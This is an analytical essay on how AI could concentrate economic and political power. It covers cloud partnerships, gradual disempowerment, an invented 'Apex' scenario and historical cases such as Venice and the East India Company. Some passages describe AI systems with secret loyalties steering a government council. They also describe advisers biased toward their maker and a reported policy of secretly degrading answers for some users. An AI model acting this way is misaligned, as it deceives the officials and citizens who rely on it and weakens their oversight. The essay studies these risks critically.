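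Cloud partnerships are more informative because somebody chose the terms of their contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents on three of them: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, appeared in January 2025, in the last days of the term of its chair, Lina Khan, a well-known critic of the big technology companies. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and revenue-sharing rights, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a laboratory to switch suppliers, limit other developers' access to computing power and talent, and give the cloud company sensitive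 information that competitors lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Cost explains why a laboratory with little revenue needs a rich partner that owns data centres, but not why the laboratory should promise to use only that partner's. The promise may have an innocent reason too, since a company that builds a data centre for one customer wants to be sure the customer will stay. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now also rents from at least two others. If exclusivity was meant to keep OpenAI dependent on Microsoft, it didn't last, perhaps because no single supplier could meet OpenAI's needs.

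In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former FTC litigator who now runs a competition law firm takes a harder view, arguing that cloud companies are taking controlling stakes in AI firms and so steering the industry to serve their own infrastructure. "Controlling" is too strong for the newest investments. Alongside its November 2026 IPO, Anthropic offered shares privately to seven companies: Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, as the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026) reported. The offering was worth $26 billion, and Anthropic sought a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *TSMC ทุ่ม 1 พันล้านดอลล์ลงทุน Anthropic-OpenAI* (2026). At that valuation, the seven would together get less than 2% of the company, in addition to any stakes they already held.

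Suppliers have a reason to invest in their customers, who can spend the money on the suppliers' products. TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen 2026, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*). TSMC executive Kevin Zhang described the investments as a "reinforcing loop" that would build a larger ecosystem (quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In*). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* compares such circular deals to the late 1990s, when suppliers and customers propped up each other's share prices. Such a loop favours the laboratories that suppliers choose to back, whether or not anyone wants to exclude the rest.

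Seven different companies took part, which suggests a shared incentive more than one person's scheme. Nvidia may soon provide a natural version of the replacement test. Under its chief executive, Jensen Huang, it made more than 120 investments and guaranteed huge sums for its customers. Huang left in November 2026, and Parekh, an industry commentator, describes that support as paused. If Huang's successors resume it, incentives were probably the main cause, but if they don't, Huang's judgement mattered more than the market did. A pause of a week or two is too short to tell which is true.

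Some companies have hired away a competitor's people without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but let it stand, partly because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Microsoft wanted the researchers because talent is scarce, but it didn't have to take nearly the whole team at once. Still, Inflection's founders may have concluded that they couldn't afford to develop the next generation of models, in which case Microsoft only hastened the company's exit.

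Companies must decide what to lobby for, and similar AI companies have chosen differently. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. The two companies have similar costs and computing needs, so those pressures can't fully explain why the money went to opposite sides. Neither donation proves an aim to dominate. Companies can benefit from weak rules that barely restrict them or from strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

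### Models too dangerous to sell

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

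A laboratory that withholds a model for safety gains some of the same advantages as one that hoards it. Its researchers can use the model to build the next one, while rivals can't train on its outputs and customers can't use it to compete. Forethought's third route to a coup, in which a few insiders keep the strongest capabilities for themselves, could begin in the same way. But the laboratory also gives up revenue, and releasing a model it can't control might be worse for everyone.

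How the laboratory handles the withheld model would be better evidence of its motives. Managers worried mainly about safety would probably restrict the model's use inside the company too, and let outside evaluators examine it. Managers who cite safety while using the model throughout the business would be harder to believe, though they might be sincere about the danger of selling it and still gain a large lead.

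### A bust, and a drift

Wheeler argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 3 November 2026) that the concentration could get worse if the boom ends badly. In a bust like those that struck the railways, dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals unless regulators act first. A laboratory that depends on investors would run out of money when they lost confidence. A company with a profitable search engine or online shop could then buy its chips and models and hire its staff cheaply.

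The railways offer a nineteenth-century precedent for consolidation after a bust. In an interview by the journalist Derek Thompson, a historian describes crashes in 1873 and the following two decades, most of which began with the railways. After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt American lines into larger systems. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also predicts consolidation after a bust, but cautions that the comparison may be too reassuring. Earlier booms left behind infrastructure whose benefits spread widely, whereas the owners of AI data centres may keep more of the gains. Open-weight models might help spread the benefits, as cheap leftover track did.

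Wheeler's argument requires the dominant companies to survive the bust with money to spend. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School thought they were well insulated, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025). But six months later, Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments may have less to spend on acquisitions in a crash than it does now.

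Wheeler led the cable and wireless industries' lobbying groups before becoming a regulator. He now has ties to Harvard and to Brookings, which has taken donations from several of the companies concerned. He has long favoured tougher regulation of these companies, which his argument supports. According to PYMNTS's summary of an earlier article, he accused them of using openness to grow and then closing their systems to entrench their dominance. That would be design, or at least a habit. A company with enough cash can buy a failing rival in a crash without any such plan.

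In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski says the drift is "not by design". He blames the incentives of a few organisations and people, whose decisions are mostly rational and well-intentioned but together concentrate power. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities that made many of the founding discoveries can't afford to work at the frontier. He proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons that would give independent scientists substantial computing power.

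Konwinski has a stake in that remedy because businesses like his gain from wide access to good models. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and the AI search company Perplexity, and he started an institute that funds computing research. He may still be right about the incentives, but his own examples give people's choices a larger role than the word "drift" suggests. He credits the open internet to people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, who kept its foundations open when powerful telecom and computing companies had reasons to close them.

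His main example from AI is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic had a commercial incentive to protect its lead, but somebody there still had to decide to do it secretly. After researchers objected, the company reversed the policy.

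## Can economic dominance become political control without a seizure?

A company can dominate its market and still have little say over elections, wars or tax rates. Even the largest companies are small relative to the world economy. Walmart has the highest revenue, about $680 billion a year, which equals only 0.6% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Large companies also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate (Amazon needs 1.5 million of them). A dominant AI company could gain political control without a coup only if it outgrew these limits or they weakened.

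In the profile she wrote for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Rose Hadshar describes two routes to political power besides a power grab. Economic forces could make a few actors so rich that they can easily influence or bypass governments. "Epistemic interference" could leave most people unable to understand what is happening or to act together against it. Hadshar worries most about combinations of all three routes. A co-author of Forethought's report on coups, she said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that she gives the economic and epistemic routes more weight than her co-author Tom Davidson does.

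In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process that does not require anyone to act with bad intent. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and none of them can function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions responsive. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

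### Why governments might stop needing their citizens

Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the same work more cheaply, much of that wage income will go to whoever owns the AI. 80,000 Hours puts the world's spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion a year. AI companies probably wouldn't collect all of that, since competition among them would push down the price of AI work.

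Wages might rise before they fall. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow during partial automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Hadshar sees the period of growth as an opportunity, because workers whose jobs were hard to automate would have more bargaining power than they do now and could use it to strengthen institutions. But rising wages would make the warnings look mistaken while people could still act on them.

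Workers who lose their wages also lose the power to strike. A government might replace their income with generous payments, and Hadshar expects at least some redistribution. People could then be richer than before but have nothing to withhold if the government mistreated them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state makes up for people's economic weakness, but people come to depend on the state just as it loses its reasons to serve them.

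One of those reasons is tax. Governments that need taxes, soldiers and educated workers have to keep the people who supply them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil have less need to do so. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar estimated that oil provides roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have stayed one because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because 30% was too little to free the government from its taxpayers. A rich democracy that drew nearly all its revenue from AI would have institutions like Norway's but depend on a single source of revenue as heavily as Equatorial Guinea does, and none of these countries shows how that would turn out.

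The comparison with oil suggests that a government with a rich source of income can neglect its citizens, but it doesn't show that the government will obey the companies that supply the income. In Equatorial Guinea, by Hadshar's account, the ruling family treats the oil revenue as its own. A state that depends on AI revenue might likewise end up controlling its AI companies. To control the state, the companies would need something to threaten it with, such as moving their data centres abroad, or influence over what officials know and believe.

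AI companies could gain political influence by selling advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Each request is reasonable, because the systems' answers will often be better than the staff's. An official who wants to check an answer will probably ask another AI system, and if both systems come from the same supplier, they may share a bias. According to 80,000 Hours, companies might train their systems to favour the company, or the systems might develop that bias because nobody thought carefully about how training could skew them.

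Citizens could lose track of events without anyone deceiving them. Change might become too fast to follow, and competition may reward better weapons and research sooner than better fact-checking. The rich may also have better AI than everyone else and so understand events better. Deliberate manipulation could make these problems worse, for example through lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress.

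Hadshar's interviewer doubted that people would be so easy to mislead, since most still get their news from mainstream sources and few would trust a chatbot's account of the company that made it. Hadshar agreed that the problem might not get worse, since AI can also make facts easier to check. But she expects that there will eventually be too much for people to read without AI to filter it. She thinks a crude bias would be less dangerous than a slight one, because people would notice it and stop using the system. She worries less about the general public than about journalists and the Supreme Court, whose judgement does more to restrain the powerful.

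Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. In the future she imagines, party insiders rely on AI systems to help choose candidates, and the systems favor candidates who approve of the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. The voters are getting richer and see little to complain about, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

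Rival elites have more to lose and more means to resist. But Hadshar suggests they may be preoccupied with a possible war or with mass unemployment, and may not be able to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of their influence. Many of them would also own shares in the leading companies, and may not resist those companies if enormous returns on capital have made them rich.

Competition makes the process hard to stop from inside. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and the same goes for a state that insists on human soldiers. Most individual decisions therefore pass the replacement test, because another manager or minister would have done much the same. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that people as a whole will lose influence to AI systems. Hadshar thinks the difference between that and a few people holding power matters little, because the same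 pressures could lead to either.

### The Apex scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented story. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and progress becomes very fast. Competitors, including some in China, reach the same point within months. So far this is ordinary competition. The US government then brings all American AI development under a secret council of officials and laboratory executives. It plans this centralisation, but does so because it fears that China will overtake the US. Apex's executives are at least opportunists, since they use the company's lead to obtain three of the council's nine seats and to supply the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

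By 2032 AI has replaced many workers, and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Nobody in the story sets out to make the government dependent on them, but Apex then deliberately tries to merge with a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China pull ahead and cause the economy to collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's systems all run on Apex's architecture and favour Apex in ways that weaker models can't detect. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants, most of them made by Apex or Paradox, hear that the merger serves the national interest.

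By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what its other members see. The executives could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, "but they don't need to", because their systems already steer every major decision towards what they want.

Whether this counts as a power grab depends on why the systems favour Apex, which the story doesn't explain. If the executives ordered engineers to build in the bias, they gave the systems a secret loyalty and took power by stealth. If the bias came from careless training, the executives may have had no plan until they noticed that decisions kept going their way. Either way, by the end they are deliberately strengthening their hold, so there can be a plan even without a seizure. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a similar case, in which secretly loyal government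 systems ignore certain orders and follow others, so the person they serve never has to seize power openly.

Other executives in the same position would probably have accepted the council seats and pursued the merger, but fewer might have corrupted the government's advisers, so the replacement test gives different results for different parts of the story. The outcome also depended heavily on the US government, whose fear of China led it to put a supplier on the body that was supposed to oversee that supplier.

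### Could one economy outgrow the rest?

In the Apex story, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. If it began with a quarter of world output, it would end with half, since its output would rise from 25 to 75 while the rest of the world's stayed at 75. 80,000 Hours calls the extreme version of this "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company keeps growing faster than everyone else until it has more than 99% of all resources.

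Suppose an economy with 25% of world output grows by 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has managed for long, and the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 25/75, or one third, and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, about 1.26, each year. After t years the ratio is

R = (1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^t

and the economy's share of world output is R/(1 + R). It passes half after about 4.7 years, when R reaches 1. It has 77% after ten years and 97% after twenty, and passes 99%, where R is 99, after about 24.5 years. The rest of the world is by then twice as rich as it was at the start. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for this kind of outcome, in which people keep or even increase their wealth but lose influence over the economy.

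A company would need longer because it starts smaller. At the same growth rates, one that starts with 0.6% of world output would take about 22 years to reach half. Walmart's actual share is below 0.6% because its revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms produced.

Trade is one reason the calculation may fail. An economy that sells its AI abroad makes its customers more productive. If this raised the rest of the world's growth from 3% to 20%, the leader would need about 14 years to reach half of world output and 71 years to reach 99%. It could refuse to sell, but then it would lose the gains from trade and grow more slowly.

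Rivals may also catch up by copying the leader's technology. If they matched its growth after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52%. If they took ten years, it would reach 77%. The leader would therefore have to prevent imitation for decades.

Governments can tax a company, break it up or take it over as long as they control the courts and the police. The company with 0.6% of world output would reach half in about 22 years if it grew 30% a year, but would need about 46 years if taxes reduced its growth to 15%. Governments can't tax another country this way, but they can restrict its imports of chips, energy or minerals.

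Hadshar's profile adds that the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, accept losses from reduced trade and coordinate closely to stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to ignore the danger that one of its factions might later use the same method against the others. The arithmetic works from any starting share, so the first condition must have another basis, perhaps that a smaller economy would lose too much by cutting itself off. An economy with 25% would have to reach half while still trading before it could try to leave everyone else behind.

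Under these conditions, an economy is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world by accident. Ordinary growth might put it far ahead and give someone the opportunity to dominate, but keeping the technology from everyone else for twenty years would require a policy, and officials would know its purpose.

A democracy that produced 99% of world output would dominate other countries, but its own citizens might still choose its government. For a handful of people to rule, power would also have to concentrate inside that country, through a later power grab or through the loss of citizens' leverage that both Hadshar and Kulveit et al. describe.

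### Would institutions adapt?

Hadshar's interviewer questioned the claim that people need economic value to keep political power, since democracies already give votes and pensions to people who don't work. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly, and that the goodwill of the powerful is a weak protection. Workers also have a reason to protect pensioners, because they expect to become pensioners themselves. If nobody worked, the people paying for everyone else would have no such reason to protect them.

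The 80,000 Hours profile gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may never become good enough at research or persuasion to give anyone a decisive advantage. Voters, journalists and politicians have power now and will fight to keep it if they can see what is happening. Fear that AI systems won't reliably obey could slow their adoption and deter a would-be ruler from relying on them.

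Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They see institutions as an important source of stability, though one that will need serious reform. If they are right, courts, legislatures and regulators will have time to respond before a few companies become indispensable. Hadshar said in the 80,000 Hours interview that institutions could probably cope if the world kept changing at today's speed, but she doesn't expect it to.

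Slower progress helps only if people use the extra time. It would remove the danger that a company with a sudden lead acts before a court can hear a case. But Hadshar thinks epistemic interference may matter more in a slower world, because it takes a while to produce power. Her interviewer imagined values changing gradually, until leaders a generation after automation ask why they should still listen to people who contribute nothing. The change in any one year would be too small to alarm people into reversing it.

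*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. But job losses could interrupt that advance. If wages collapsed, companies would lose many of the customers who pay for AI, and millions of newly unemployed people would still be able to vote. The assumption is more plausible if automation is slow enough for investment and government payments to replace lost wages, though this would also give opponents more time to organise.

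*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides gradual disempowerment into three stages that need separate evidence: important authority passes to arrangements that rely on AI, people lose meaningful influence, and then they lose every realistic way of regaining it. A government that lets AI draft its laws has reached only the first stage if it can still reject the drafts, change suppliers or return the work to people. The merger matters so much in the Apex story because Paradox was the obvious alternative supplier, and possibly the only one able to detect a bias in Apex's advice.

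A chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. Consider four steps: labour loses most of its value, governments come to depend on a few firms for tax revenue, officials come to rely on those firms' advice, and citizens lose the means to object. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7^4, or about 24%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is about 66%. Kulveit and colleagues would argue for a figure closer to the higher one, because they expect the steps to reinforce each other. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. But governments eventually restricted tobacco, so the example also shows institutions adapting, though after great harm.

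### What experts expect

No society has gone through this process, so the available estimates are judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 80 rated power centralisation. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

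On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 11%. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

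The 18% covers more outcomes than a few people ruling the world. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, global democratic collapse, or permanent authoritarian rule. The study defines power centralisation broadly and without regard to intent, so the figure includes both planned and unplanned concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that either the five-year period is very dangerous or the panel overestimated the risks.

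Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The survey collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from CFR members, and 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America. Respondents split over how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Some 46% expected only two or three, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% chose an answer near the middle of the scale.

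Age accounts for part of the split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The oldest group was the largest, so most of a younger sample might have expected concentration. More than 60% of respondents thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a frontier laboratory would concentrate the technology further. In the Apex story, too, a government's attempt to take charge of AI reduces the number of people who control it.

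Nearly 70% of respondents expected frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors. This compares laboratories with groups such as other companies and charities, so it doesn't mean respondents expected them to overpower governments. But only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and one of the main worries was that powerful AI firms would capture their regulators.

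## Were earlier concentrations of power planned?

Merchants, a trading company and warring kings have each gained control of governments, and historians have argued in each case about whether anyone intended it. Much of the disagreement arises because historians are asking about different people or different dates. For example, a group that had no plan to take power when it began to grow rich may have had one by the time it wrote the laws.

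### How a trading contract changed the government of Venice

Venice elected its ruler, the doge, but three dynasties supplied most of the doges between 810 and 1032. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) argues that long-distance trade ended this dynastic rule. In the later tenth century the eastern Mediterranean became safer for Christian ships, and enough merchants grew rich from trade to impose limits on the doges. From 1032 a doge could no longer appoint his successor. In 1172, after a mob killed a doge whose naval expedition had failed, the leading families set up a parliament, the Great Council. The new wealth therefore dispersed political power at first.

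A contract called the colleganza allowed poor men to join this trade. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied money or goods, and a travelling merchant took them overseas. In the standard version, the investor received three quarters of any profit and the traveller one quarter. If the voyage lost money, the investor bore the loss, up to the sum he had put in.

In August 1199 Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario for a voyage to Constantinople. A voyage that went to schedule could double the capital. Agadi would then have earned 225 pounds and Stagnario 75, though Stagnario had put in no money. Stagnario's grandfather was a freed slave. By 1207 Stagnario was financing other men's voyages and advising the head of the Venetian community in Constantinople.

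The colleganza was a contract that solved a problem for investors, who could not hold a cargo at sea as security. People could adopt it without foreseeing its political effects. Commercial wealth was the way into the Great Council, so by making new people rich, the contract also brought them into government. Some of the wealth came from conquest. Venice helped capture Constantinople in 1204 and acquired colonies, and the people who ran them were very well paid.

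Venice already had an elite in the late 13th century, but a rich family couldn't count on staying in it. Puga and Trefler measured how open the council was by compiling 8,178 names from its surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296. At the start of that period, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the original families had lost all their seats, and 50 families that had none at the start held 13% of the council. Even the Faliers, one of the city's founding families, slipped from sixth place to seventeenth.

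### Closing the Great Council

Between 1286 and 1296, wealthy families proposed four motions to secure their hold on the council, and all failed. Another motion passed on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the previous four years could now sit again with the support of only 12 members of the Council of Forty, a smaller body that the old families controlled. Newcomers faced much greater obstacles. More laws followed, until in 1323 a man could take a seat only if his father and grandfather had sat before him. Historians call this process the Serrata, or closure.

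The council more than doubled in size even as it was closing, from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Puga and Trefler interpret their admission as a way to placate people who might otherwise have led a revolt. Armed opponents did try to overturn the new order, in 1300 and again in 1310. After the second attempt, the ruling families created the Council of Ten, which hunted down the rebels and grew into a secret police.

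Puga and Trefler use a mathematical model to explain the timing. Its council members would always gain from shutting others out, but they wait until they could defeat the revolt that might follow. Suppose that one council member is worth k outsiders in a fight. If P_H is the share of the population rich enough for a seat, and P_M is the share with middling wealth who still hope for one, a revolt fails once

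k × P_H ≥ P_M

If k is 4 and the poor make up 60% of the city, closure becomes safe when the rich reach 8%, because 4 × 8% equals the remaining 32%. Keeping outsiders out of trade is more dangerous, since it also hurts the poor who work as travelling merchants. The rulers must therefore enlarge their group before they restrict trade, which matches the order of events in Venice.

The model assumes that councillors are pure opportunists, whose wishes stay the same while their chances of achieving them improve. The membership lists don't show whether this was true. The real council rejected closure four times, so some members must have disliked the idea or feared the consequences.

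Restrictions on trade came next. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their own assessed wealth, which ruled out the kind of voyage that had made Stagnario's fortune. During the 1320s the state also took over the galley convoys that carried silk, spices and other valuable cargo. It auctioned the use of each galley, and only nobles could bid.

Puga and Trefler looked for the effects in 381 surviving colleganza contracts. They counted merchants as commoners if their families had not sat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323. Commoners took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261 and 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 contracts from 1324 onwards. So the decline began well before the new law.

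All 34 of the late contracts come from one notary, a priest named Felice de Merlis, whose clients may have been unusual. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 contracts from the seven years before the law. If nothing had changed, a drop at least as large as the one that followed would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. The contracts therefore support the story but don't prove it. The rule about galley auctions is better evidence of what the nobles wanted, because it openly excluded commoners.

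Being a noble didn't guarantee a share of the proceeds. Between 1495 and 1529, twelve families held half of all shares in the galley trade. The richest families used marriage to pool capital. Puga and Trefler also mapped 6,959 marriages between noble families and found that none of the families admitted during the enlargement had become important in this network by the fifteenth century. The leading families sometimes controlled whole convoys. In 1506 one merchant told his son, who was in charge of a galley, to agree with the other operators to force down the price of wool in Valencia. When the operators got home, they colluded again to raise the price.

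Historians disagree about how deliberate the closure of Venice's Great Council was. Janeković Römer (2018) reviews the dispute in *Zatvaranje dubrovačkog plemstva i vijeća u političkom i društvenom kontekstu*, a study of Dubrovnik's nobility. Frederic Lane thought that the law of 1297 was a reform that enlarged the council and calmed its factions, whereas Gaetano Cozzi saw a closure that the ruling class had carefully prepared. Some chronicles mention only the enlargement. The later Venetian writer Marin Sanudo claimed that the old families had secretly agreed to keep out men of low birth.

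Kohl (2014), in *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323*, collects the laws and treats them as a gradual reform that took more than a generation. This account is compatible with both Lane's and Cozzi's. Some of those who voted in 1297 may have wanted only orderly elections, but by 1323, when the council made seats hereditary, its members almost certainly knew whom they were excluding.

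### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company acquired a government much faster. Its royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia, and by the 1750s it had soldiers and fortified trading posts in India. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's post at Calcutta after a quarrel over its fortifications and trading privileges. Robert Clive, a Company officer, recovered it with a force from Madras. He and his colleagues then joined Bengali bankers and courtiers in a plot to replace the nawab. They defeated him at Plassey in June 1757, while a large part of his army stood by under Mir Jafar, whom the plotters had chosen to succeed him.

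The officers at Plassey had a plan, but it was probably just to install a friendlier nawab who would pay them well. Clive alone received about £234,000. The Company's directors in London had not ordered the plot and couldn't have stopped it, because a letter took around six months to arrive. They wanted profitable trade and complained about the cost of wars. Their officers earned small salaries and made their fortunes from private trade and gifts from Indian rulers, so an officer could get rich from an intervention that cost the shareholders money.

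One intervention led to another. Mir Jafar couldn't pay everything he had promised, and in 1760 the officers replaced him with Mir Qasim. They went to war with Mir Qasim in 1763, largely because he wouldn't accept their claim to trade privately without paying duties. The next year, the Company's army defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, at Buxar. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces in return for a fixed annual payment. Clive expected the Company to have about £1.65 million a year left over.

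Clive had been thinking about this for years by then. In January 1759 he wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war with France, that it would be easy to take full control of Bengal. He suggested that the territory might be too large for a trading company and that the nation should consider holding it. Pitt didn't pursue the idea. Clive seems to have been acting opportunistically in 1757, but by 1765 he looks much more like a plotter. The directors mostly reacted to what he and his colleagues had done, though the shareholders voted to raise their dividend from 6% to 10% once news of the revenues arrived.

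The French company's experience suggests that other officers would not have behaved differently. From the late 1740s its governor in southern India, Joseph-François Dupleix, backed claimants to local thrones in exchange for land and revenue. His superiors in Paris disliked the expense and recalled him in 1754. Employees of both companies could profit from Indian politics long before anyone at home could object.

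Parliament intervened when the Company, despite its new revenues, ran out of money and needed a government loan by 1772. The Regulating Act of 1773 put Bengal under a governor-general and a council whose first members Parliament named. It also set up a supreme court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about the government and revenues of India. The India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's political affairs.

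The 1784 act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes, honour and policy, and it restricted the governor-general's power to start wars. Conquest continued anyway, and was especially rapid under Lord Wellesley from 1798. Parliament had taken 16 years after Plassey to regulate the Company's government and 27 to take charge of it. Its intervention reduced the Company's independence but made British rule in Bengal more secure than a bankrupt company could have made it.

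### Was Britain absent-minded?

The Cambridge historian John Robert Seeley gave the best-known verdict on whether earlier concentrations of power were planned when he wrote in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that Britain seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". The book sold 80,000 copies within two years, according to Aldrich, and people still quote the remark to suggest that nobody intended the empire.

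In context, the remark is a complaint about indifference. Seeley went on to say that the British had not let their expansion affect their imaginations or change their ways of thinking. *John Robert Seeley* (Parry, 2024) explains that Seeley wanted his students to regard expansion across North America as the most important story in modern British history, and to lead a more rigorous debate about Britain's duties as a world power. The people acquiring an empire can pay close attention to it even when the public ignores it.

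Seeley also believed that the conquest of India was largely unintended, but he recognised that Britain's large trade with India naturally suggested another explanation, which could fairly be called opportunism. *The Expansion of England* sets out this theory in a later lecture. Traders first established settlements, then defended them against Indian rulers and the French, and only afterwards formed the ambition to extend their trade further.

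Historians have since questioned how free of political ambition the traders were at first. Philip Stern, in *The Company-State* (2011), argues that the Company had acted as a government since the seventeenth century, so the grant of 1765 didn't suddenly turn merchants into rulers. As early as 1687 its directors wrote of laying the foundations of a lasting English dominion in India. The Company was then at war with the Mughal empire, which defeated it and made it pay for a pardon. That defeat makes it hard to treat Plassey as the next step in a seventy-year plan. Clive's letter to Pitt is stronger evidence against the idea of absent-mindedness, because Clive was in a position to take Bengal when he discussed whether Britain should have it.

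### States as a by-product of war

The people who built the new government in Bengal wanted its revenues, but the sociologist Charles Tilly described rulers who built governments largely because they wanted something else. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares European states to protection rackets and their founders to "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs". *The State as Organized Crime* (Labaree, 2021) adds that the people who turned feudal kingdoms into states wanted to wage war effectively against competitors, and were not trying to construct centralised power with stable funding and a monopoly on violence.

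A king can pay for a single campaign with loans or plunder, but a permanent army requires regular taxes. To collect them, he needs people to assess property, keep accounts and deal with those who refuse. Bankers will lend him more if they see that the taxes come in reliably. When the war ends, many of these officials stay, so the next war starts with a larger administration than the last. Neighbouring rulers have to keep up or risk losing their territory. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

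Tilly's comparison of Prussia and England supports the idea that bureaucracy grew as a by-product of raising money for war. Prussia was poor, and its rulers needed an enormous administration to raise enough money for an army that could match its neighbours'. English governments could use a smaller administration because they were taxing a rich commercial economy. If rulers had wanted bureaucracy for its own sake, we would have less reason to expect the largest administration where money was hardest to raise.

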